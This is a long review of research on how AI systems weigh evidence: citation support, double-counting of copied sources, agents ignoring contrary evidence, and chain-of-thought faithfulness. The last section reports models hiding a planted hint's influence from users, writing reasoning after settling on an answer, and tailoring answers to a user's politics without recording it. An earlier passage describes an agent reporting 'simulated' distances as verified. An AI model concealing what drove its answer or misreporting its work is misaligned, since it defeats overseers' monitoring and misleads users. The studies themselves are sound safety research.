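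Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate by doctors' standards. Support and truth are separate, but support is still useful because a reader who can't judge the medicine can open the cited page and see whether the advice is there.

### The forensic rule

Forensic experts have a similar rule that their wording must not claim more than their findings support. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, for example, an expert with limited data gives a range instead of a single figure. Wang and colleagues state almost the same rule for citations: a claim must not be stronger than its source in relation, certainty, scope, time or number.

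But a forensic expert measures the strength of evidence against a rival hypothesis, and these checks mostly don't. Suppose a study finds that a disorder is more common in children whose mothers took a drug. One hypothesis is that the drug causes the disorder, and a rival is that the mothers' illness does. If the finding is equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the study doesn't favour the drug over the illness as the cause. A judge model that sees only the claim and the passage has to generate the rival hypothesis on its own. SmoothScore's skeptic agent comes closer to the expert's method because it looks for alternatives, but it searches only the documents that the report cites.

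SmoothScore penalises only overstatement, although a likelihood ratio can also be too low. A report could therefore score a perfect 1 if every conclusion were hedged until it meant very little. ForceBench partly guards against this, because a judge has to rate the justified claim above the overstated one. When Luna and Sonnet 5 had both the documents and the instructions, they wrote reports with about a tenth fewer main conclusions. In most of Singha Roy and colleagues' examples, the central point remained, with its conditions added, but they didn't measure how often a conclusion had become weaker than the evidence allowed.

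## Do AI systems count the same evidence twice, and can it be caught?

An answer can be too confident even when every citation supports its claim, because several of the cited sources may repeat the same original source. In the warehouse case, the news article and the insurer's memo both repeated the investigator's report. A model that cites all three for where the fire began would pass a check of each citation, even though it has only one independent source.

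How much a further report adds depends on how it relates to the earlier ones. An exact copy adds nothing, and neither does a paraphrase, though it looks more like a new source. A second paper about the same clinical trial may add information, such as results after a longer follow-up, but it isn't a second trial. Reports that share a source can still contain separate mistakes. Suppose three people say an alarm rang at 2:10, and all of them read the time from the same wall clock. The second and third reports make it less likely that the first person misread the clock, but they add less than they would if each person had used their own watch, because an error in the clock would affect all three.

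### Weighing reports when the overlap is known

With real documents, nobody knows exactly how much weight overlapping reports deserve. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) therefore uses 2,976 artificial problems with exact answers. In each problem, two sources each form a view of a hidden value, which is either 0 or 1, and each source sends out three reports. Each report has a 0.65 probability of being correct. The correlation between the errors of reports from the same source ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together).

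When the correlation is 0.3, each source is right with probability 0.749, and each report reverses its source's view with probability 0.199. Suppose all three reports from one source say 1. Either the source said 1 and every report passed this on correctly, or it said 0 and every report reversed it. If the hidden value is 1, the probability of three such reports is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

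and if the hidden value is 0, it is

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or about 2.9. One report alone has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and three independent reports would have a ratio of 6.4.

| Correlation between one source's reports | Likelihood ratio of three agreeing reports | Number of independent reports they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 3 |
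| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

The prompt gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol everything they needed to calculate the probability, including which reports shared a source, all the input probabilities and the correlation. On a low reasoning setting, the models came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of their 5,952 answers. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a copy or a paraphrase of another. The models treated copies and paraphrases almost identically, and gave a new report from the same source the right amount of extra weight.

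Weaker models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. When three reports were worth only one, it treated them as worth about 2.9. Two older open models gave them even more weight, 3.4 for Qwen2.5 32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, instead repeated the starting probability in more than half of its answers.

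The strongest models can evidently do this calculation when someone describes exactly how the evidence arose. When the researchers described the correlation only in words and withheld the other details, Opus matched the exact answer in about a third of cases and Sol in under half. Some loss was unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained enough information to work out the exact answer. The problems were also small. In Keppens's test, which used a larger network of 14 variables, GPT-5.4 double counted the second trace even though it had a complete description.

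### When counting each source once makes things worse

An obvious precaution is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues added a sentence that told the models to use the earliest report from each source and ignore the others. This table gives the average squared difference between a model's probability and the exact one, so lower is better:

| Correlation | Opus and Sol, no instruction | Opus and Sol, count once | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, count once |
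|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction hurt Opus and Sol most when the correlation was 0. Their average squared error was 0.044, so their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points.

This happened because reports can share a source without sharing its errors. At a correlation of 0, the sources are always right and each report errs independently, so all six count as separate evidence. Suppose 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start and all six reports are 1. Six ratios of 1.86 multiply to odds of about 41:1, or 98%. The instruction was to count only two of the reports, which gives odds of 3.4:1, or 78%. Opus and Sol followed it exactly and so ignored four useful reports. Ignoring those four is correct at a correlation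 of 1, because they then add no information.

Haiku already gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it once the overlap was large. Luna also improved at a correlation of 0, although it rarely gave the answer the instruction called for. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on the model and the evidence. It suits the three warehouse documents, but it would be a mistake to apply it to three separate experiments just because they came from the same laboratory.

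A gentler note, which told the models that copies add nothing and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting different reports from one source, did almost no harm. But it reduced Haiku's error at a correlation of 1 by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. A better rule might be to take the majority view of each source's reports and count that once. The researchers calculate that when the correlation is 0, this rule has less than half the error of using the earliest report, but they haven't yet tried it on models.

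### Two papers from one trial

Shao and colleagues told the models how the evidence arose, but in medicine a model has to identify that two papers report the same trial and then account for the overlap. Krishna and colleagues tested these abilities separately. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The initial evidence came from a trial called STRIVE. They then offered two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE.

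When asked which further paper was independent of the initial evidence, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten calls for erenumab and all ten for each of two similar cases, about asthma and kidney disease. In other calls, it saw only one of the further papers and had to assess the evidence and state whether the new paper was independent corroboration. When that paper came from the same trial as the initial evidence, GPT-5.5 wrongly said yes in all five calls for each case. It easily recognised exact repeats of a paper.

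In two later cases, about HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5 again counted the same evidence twice in four of five calls. The researchers then told it to group the papers by trial before judging them, and gave it labels for doing so. GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake in both cases and still gave the independent trial credit every time. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B made the mistake in every call, with or without the grouping instructions.

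Krishna and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a shared trial and still fail to account for it. They base this on five cases chosen to test this contrast. Repeating a call doesn't add another case, because it shows only how consistent the model is. A difference between the two tasks' prompts could also explain much of the gap. The first prompt defined independent evidence and excluded secondary analyses of the same study. The second didn't define it, so GPT-5.5 may have been using a looser idea of corroboration. In the kidney disease case, a general statement that papers from one trial can't independently corroborate each other was enough to remove the mistake.

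The study also measured a label, not a level of confidence. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 became too sure that the drugs worked.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed, and likewise found that a model can identify a feature of the evidence without letting it affect the answer. When two Qwen models had a structured record of the facts, adding an explicit principle for weighing those facts made the models 39 and 47 percentage points more sensitive to how reliable the sources were. It therefore seems worth telling a model how to use information about sources, as well as supplying it.

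Grouping evidence by source is safe only if the groups are right. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed the grouping while keeping the content the same. Wrongly splitting one group into several increased the effect of the evidence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate groups reduced it by 9 to 32 points. A checker who merges two independent trials because their titles are similar could distort the answer about as much as one who misses a duplicate.

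### Reprints and rewrites in the news

News articles rarely carry an identifier like a trial number, and many are copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only part of a larger collection and missed reworded copies. Most of the matches in a sample were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. About a fifth were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

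The researchers then tested whether copies persuade models. They made up false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing to go on except the reports. This is how often each model accepted the false claims:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
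| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note made no clear difference. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies was too small to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once, so removing copies can't help it much.

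Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given a note that three copies of a report were one source. The copies should have been as convincing as a single report, which persuaded the model 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have taken the note as a warning that the source was bad. All four models are at least a year old, so newer ones may handle such notes better.

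Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite of double counting. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with messages that proposed an answer. The models largely discounted an exact repeat of a message. A different second message with the same answer moved them further, but by less than the first had. The models may have undercounted this second message, since a reasoner who thought the two were independent would have given it full weight.

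One difference between the studies is that each copy in the news experiment came from a different outlet. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three copies to the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims. Models may be reacting to how many names or wordings they see rather than where the information came from. That would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro found three differently worded reports more convincing than three identical ones, even though different wording doesn't show that anyone checked the claim independently.

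### Tracing a shared source

If a model doesn't reliably discount copies, a program can remove them before the model reads the evidence. Metales and colleagues first compared the five-word sequences in each pair of articles. This caught 92% of reprints that had been lightly edited, for example by removing the first line, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased.

The second test lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article and flags the article as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are new. A rewrite usually keeps the original's details, while a reporter who investigates an event tends to find another witness or figure. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 was told to invent extra details. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

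They tried both tests together on 15,084 real articles after inserting true and false claims into them. The program grouped the articles it classified as copies and gave phi4 only one from each group.

| How the false claim spread | phi4's acceptance with all reports | With one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
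| Two sources that coordinated but didn't copy | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints looks better than it should, because the researchers had used the first test to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The drawback was small for phi4, which accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer of the true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also been leading it to accept true claims.

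These tests work much less well on ordinary journalism. When journalists had written different articles from the same source, the second test recognised only 11 of 63 pairs. A journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds a few names and figures, so the article looks new even if its main claim isn't. The warehouse article could easily have passed as new if the journalist had added a quotation from a neighbour. Neither test detected sources that coordinate without copying, as the last row of the table shows.

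Even a good detector can miss a copy when there are many. If it catches each copy with probability 0.92 and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies, and a missed copy looks like a second source. In practice, the misses may cluster in a few articles. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the detector caught every rewrite of 17 articles, so all its misses came from the other three.

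Better evidence is often found outside the text. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, who owns each outlet, when each article appeared, and whether articles contain the same errors. Shared errors are especially useful because two reporters who visit the same fire should agree on the street, but they are unlikely to misspell the owner's name in the same way unless one copied the other or both used the same document.

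Medicine has better tools for catching double counting, because many trials have registration numbers. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, calls on reviewers to link all reports of the same study while keeping the useful information from each. Krishna and colleagues mention Aggregator, a tool that uses publication records to predict which papers come from the same trial. A checker could give a model these links along with the papers. For an internal report or an insurer's memo, someone usually has to check the document or ask its author.

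### When the overlap remains unknown

A checker who knows where the evidence came from still has to decide how much the overlap matters. As with the warehouse article, she needs to estimate how likely the later report was, given the earlier one, if the conclusion is true and if it is false.

Often she won't be able to answer that question precisely. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have the same difficulty when they don't know how far the sensors share errors, so they use cautious rules that give up some information to avoid double counting. As the count-once instruction showed, such caution discards useful evidence when the reports turn out to be independent.

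A checker can instead calculate the result at both extremes and see whether the difference matters. In the warehouse case without the power log, the two results are so far apart that she should find out who copied whom. With the log included, even if the sources are fully independent, the probability of a faulty charger is only 62%. That is too low to state flatly that a charger caused the fire, so she can reject the statement without tracing the documents.

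## Can ignored contrary evidence be detected?

The power log in the warehouse case recorded the charging bench's circuit as off for the 90 minutes before the fire. A model that blames a faulty charger can ignore the log in three ways, and a checker needs different material to find each of them:

| Kind of ignored evidence | In the warehouse case | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | The model opened the log, but its answer doesn't refer to it | The full record of the model's work |
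| Acknowledged but given no weight | The model notes that the circuit was off and still asserts that a charger caused the fire | The answer, if the acknowledgement is there, or else the full record |
| Never sought | The log was in a folder that the model could have opened but didn't | A fresh search |

The full record, which researchers call a trace or trajectory, contains the model's searches, the documents it opened, the results from its tools and its working notes.

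An answer can mention contrary evidence and rightly give it little weight, for instance because a maintenance note shows that the log's clock was wrong. A checker therefore has to look for a reason for the low weight. She can also ask the model for the probability of a faulty charger with and without the log. With the invented numbers used earlier, the log should lower that probability from 50% to 9%. If the model's two probabilities are nearly the same and it gives no reason to doubt the log, it has mentioned the log without using it.

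Failing to look for evidence is a fault only if it was reasonable to look. A model can't be expected to open every document, but if it concludes that an electrical device was the cause, it should check whether the device had power.

### Patterns in the record

Most research on this problem studies agents, which are models that work towards a goal in steps by choosing tools and reading the results. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific areas. The tasks included working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and identifying the metal ions in a solution.

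To study the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the records into graphs. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. It then drew links between the steps, such as one from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. A program searched the graphs for fixed patterns. These are the three that bear most on ignored evidence:

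| Pattern | What the graph contains | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | Evidence that the agent collected and never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contradiction without repair | Evidence against a hypothesis, but no revision or alternative | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence that leads the agent to replace its hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |

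Overall, models left gathered evidence unused in 68% of traces and revised a refuted claim in 26%. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 searched for molecules with a particular formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list.

A single unused result of any kind is enough to count toward the 68%, so that figure is not the rate at which agents ignored contrary evidence. The rate was highest, at 82%, for tasks with a routine procedure, where an agent might list the files in a folder and need nothing from the list. Contradiction without repair, which is closer to the fault in the warehouse answer, was much less common.

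The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never encounter a refutation and so have nothing to revise. For Sonnet 4.5, traces with a revision after refutation were nearly twice as common as traces with an unrepaired contradiction, so its record is better than it looks from the 26% alone.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with Sonnet 4.5's labels 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. But they were mostly reviewing labels and links that the model had already produced, and they marked nearly all of them correct. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model found every link, and evidence counts as unused when a link is missing. The model was told to draw only links that the text explicitly supported. An agent that used a result without saying so would appear to have ignored it, so the 68%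 is probably too high.

The paper's appendix also gives conflicting figures for evidence non-uptake. The rate is 88% for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o in the text, but the table beside it has the lower figures above. The GPT-4o version is from 2024, and the other two models are from 2025.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, Claude identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure and looked for anything that contradicted the mistake before the failure became visible.

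Such evidence existed in 68 of the runs, and agents acted on it in 7. In 41, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not act on it. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A checker who read only the final answers would have missed the evidence in at least those 41 runs, but one who had the full record could in principle have found it in all 68.

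The 7 out of 68 is not an estimate of how often agents act on contrary evidence in general. The collection contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent acted on contrary evidence and then succeeded. The runs came from datasets published in 2025, and Wang and colleagues did not have humans check how reliably Claude labelled them.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief behind the old plan.

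### Failing to recognise contrary evidence

A model can have evidence against its conclusion and fail to recognise it as such. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with networks of 20 invented genes. Each network had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. A model could turn genes up, down or off and observe the effect on three visible traits. It then had to name the fault.

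The researchers had built the networks, so they knew which experiments were discriminating, meaning they would give different results for the true fault and for a rival that also fitted the first symptoms. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Where such rivals and experiments existed, the models ran at least one discriminating experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

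The models had plenty of time to use the evidence, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one. In one session, a model suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but the model still named G008 fourteen experiments later.

The gap between 91% and 30% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an experiment can rule out one rival but not others. In 15 of the 39 networks where the experiments together could identify the true fault, no single experiment ruled out every rival.

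To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same 43 experimental records, each cut off just before the original model made its diagnosis:

| What the model received with the record | Correct answers, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, and the result each one predicted for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults | 51–74% |
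| Nothing else | 37–77% |

When told what results to expect from each fault, the models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it. They were much worse at working out the expected results themselves, and a likelihood ratio depends on those expectations.

The models also treated uninformative results as evidence. When two faults predicted almost the same result, the models correctly labeled the result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to it.

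Ignored contrary evidence is harder to detect when a model reports every result accurately but fails to identify which ones contradict its conclusion, because a judge model reading the report may fail in the same way. Results from the artificial networks may overstate how common this is in practice, because the invented genes prevented the models from using background knowledge. In more familiar cases, models can use background facts, such as that chargers need electricity.

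### Searches that stop too soon

*DRNoise* (2026) tested what happens when a ready-made answer conflicts with scattered records. One of its 100 tasks was to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gave the answer, so the model had to combine certificates with delivery records. The researchers then added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier.

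Four of the five models the researchers tested did well without a false document. When the researchers added one to each task, those models' accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. They analyzed GPT-5.4 more closely and found that it had retrieved at least one true record in every task, but usually not enough of them. It made 4.5 searches on average, down from 7.1 without the false document, and collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45.

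In some runs, the model already had records that refuted the false answer, so a checker could find the conflict in the trace. In other runs, the model stopped searching before it reached those records, so the checker would have to finish the search herself.

Whether an agent more often overlooks evidence it has retrieved or stops searching too early depends on the model. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 classified the errors of two search agents on about 400 questions. The agent built on GPT-5-mini overlooked useful evidence it had already retrieved in 6 cases and stopped searching too early in 174. The agent built on MiroThinker-30B, an open model, overlooked retrieved evidence in 50 cases and stopped too early in 18. These counts include missing evidence of every kind, not just contrary evidence. Reading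 the trace would therefore catch a much larger share of what the MiroThinker agent missed than of what the GPT-5-mini agent missed.

A search can also be long and still one-sided. The first documents a model reads influence what it searches for next, so early support for a conclusion can lead it to find more. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker can't detect this from the final report alone, since every citation may be accurate. The paper proposes a statistical correction for cases where the checker has a fixed pool of documents and knows how likely the model was to choose each one.

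Suppose the pool contains ten studies, five for a conclusion (scored +1) and five against it (−1), so the average is 0. The model opens one study. It chooses each supporting study with probability 0.18 and each opposing one with probability 0.02. Over many searches, the average score of what it reads is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

which looks like strong support. The correction divides each score by the number of studies times the probability of choosing that study. A supporting study then counts as 1/(10 × 0.18), or 0.56, and an opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.02), or −5. The average becomes

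0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0

which is correct. However, a single search gives either 0.56 or −5, and neither is any use alone. Xiao and colleagues therefore combine the correction with a prediction of each document's score that they fix before the search begins.

On questions from medical reviews, the combined method reduced the average error by 9% compared with averaging the documents the model had read. It also made the estimate 39% less sensitive to whether supporting or opposing documents came first. Using the correction without the prediction was slightly worse than making no correction. With a publicly available research agent and a different set of questions, the combined method reduced the average error by 60% and the sensitivity to document order by 87%.

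If the model had no chance of reaching some documents, the method can give only a range. With a fifth of the pool out of reach, the range is 0.4 wide on the scale from −1 to 1. The method also estimates only which way the whole pool leans, so a checker can learn from it that a search was one-sided, but not which document the model should have read. Outside an experiment, few checkers will have a fixed pool or know the selection probabilities.

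### Whether strong current models still do this

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 research tasks. Agents often failed to check what they had written against what they had found, and the same patterns of failure recurred in all eight systems. Failing to make this check is a broader fault than ignoring contrary evidence, and the shared patterns don't show that the strongest models fail as often as the others.

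The clearest evidence about newer models comes from SmoothScore's skeptic agent, which often found that a report's conclusions left out important qualifications from its own sources. Strong models evidently still understate contrary evidence, though GPT-5.6 Sol did so much less often than Claude Opus 5.5.

Agents do sometimes report unfavourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents wrote research papers. Seven of the 11 people surveyed about the projects had expected the agents to select or manipulate favourable results. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how often agents do this, but reading the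 full record let the researchers rule out omissions that the papers alone might not have revealed.

### Requiring a list of contrary evidence

The cheapest remedy is to make the model list the evidence against its conclusion and explain why the conclusion survives each item. Nobody seems to have tested exactly this, but researchers have tested instructions to verify evidence. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted documents that supported a false conclusion among the sources available to a research agent, and measured how often its reports adopted the conclusion. They ran the agent with three different models. The table compares their results with those for GPT-5.4 in *DRNoise*:

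| Remedy | Correct answers in *DRNoise* | Reports adopting the false conclusion in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 60–76% |
| General instruction to verify | 28% | 37–57% |
| Instructions to check summaries against records | 64–67% | Not tested |
| Second model that searches and revises | Not tested | 20–58% |
| General instruction and second model | Not tested | 15–62% |
| All the relevant records supplied | 91% | Not tested |

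General instructions helped, but most of the errors remained. The more specific instructions in *DRNoise* worked much better, partly because they were written for the kind of misleading document the researchers used. A user who doesn't know what kind to expect may not get the same improvement.

The gene experiments suggest that the list should also state, for each rival explanation, what the evidence would look like if that explanation were true. The model should then compare this with what it found. In the warehouse case, writing "if a charger caused the fire, the bench had power shortly before" would make the log's importance obvious. The list should include evidence that undercuts a support link as well as evidence that rebuts the conclusion.

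One reason for caution is that Gogleva and colleagues supplied correct predictions, whereas a model would have to produce its own. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses requires intelligence analysts to make a similar comparison, and it didn't make them more accurate. A model could also fill the list with objections that are easy to answer. But whatever the model's skill, a required list gives a checker a statement to compare with the record, such as "I found no evidence against this conclusion".

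### Assigning a second model

A second model that hasn't already reached a conclusion could search for the contrary evidence instead. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught the mistake in 70 of their 95 failed runs. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a model, so 70 is closer to an upper limit than a measured effect.

Zhu and colleagues tested a checker that went through the finished report claim by claim and revised it. After revision, between 20% and 58% of the reports still endorsed the false conclusion. The checker was the same model that had written the report, and it searched the same sources, so it could find the planted documents and rely on them again. For one of the three models, Intern-S1-Pro, combining the checker with the instruction to verify gave slightly worse results than either remedy alone.

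The models could recognise the planted documents as false. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five search-enabled models all identified as misleading when asked to check them, and those five included all three models that then adopted false conclusions while writing reports. A second model may therefore do better by checking individual sources before they enter the report than by revising the report afterwards.

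Detection also depends on what the second model can read. Fei and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 50 research runs. A judge with access to the code, data and logs found 80.7% of the types of failure that the experts marked, and 85.4% of its own findings were correct. A judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5%, and 70.2% of its findings were correct. The first judge also followed a detailed checklist and could run code, so access to the files explains only part of the difference.

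### Disclosing the full record

The law can require a party to disclose evidence against its own case. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and the parties to a civil case can demand relevant documents from each other. Similarly, a checker could be given every search the model ran, every document it opened and every tool result, including those the answer doesn't use. The checker could then find evidence that the model saw but didn't mention.

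*DRNoise* provides the largest measured effect of supplying more of the evidence. GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly when given all the relevant records together with the false document. The test conditions were favourable, because a real record also contains much irrelevant material. The test also measured whether the answering model could use the evidence, not whether a checker could find an omission.

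Disclosure works in litigation partly because an opponent has a strong reason to read the documents. A model's record has no such reader unless someone assigns one, so disclosure works best when combined with a second model, which needs the record to find evidence the first one left out.

A record can't contain evidence that the model never retrieved, but its list of searches can show where to look. If the model searched for charger faults six times and never for the power supply, the checker knows to search for the power supply next.

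## What if the stated reasons are not what produced the answer?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Faithfulness therefore concerns basis, not support or truth. The lawyer who trusted his fortune-telling cards gave the court good reasons, but they weren't what had convinced him.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, with a test for each:

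| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Insert a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing helps the model to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove some of the reasoning, and see whether the answers change |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

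### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In the usual version, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong answer. The hint might say that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

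Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a similar test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A judge model decided whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A cruder keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, first in the reasoning and then in the final answer. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reasoning shows reliance on the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
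|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most to someone who sees only the answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never to the user.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared the judge with a second classifier that counted any mention of certain phrases as an acknowledgement. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under that classifier and seventh under the judge. Rates from studies that used different classifiers therefore can't be compared.

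The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

Newer models have the same problem when information reaches them indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model had information about a user's politics and had to discuss a county vote on resettling refugees. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked the model's reasoning for a decision to tailor the answer.

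All 15 models recorded this less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Some answers might have matched the preference anyway, although the researchers counted only questions on which the model had been noncommittal without it. The result is worrying for evidence checking because a model that researches a question gets most of its material through tools.

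### Altering the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The arithmetic test used a different type of corruption from the others, but difficulty still mattered when they held the type constant. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder multi-step arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and a small model trained to reason showed a weaker version of it.

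Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. Their test shows how easily a wrong step misleads a model, which isn't quite the same as showing whether the original step helped it. Someone who finds "2 + 3 = 7" in their notes may silently carry on with 5, even though they would have relied on the notes if the notes had been correct.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared it with a second model that could read only the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B near the start, well before the second model could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's lead was much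 smaller, especially with DeepSeek-R1. The models therefore seem to need their written reasoning for hard questions, but on easy ones they seem to write much of it after settling on an answer.

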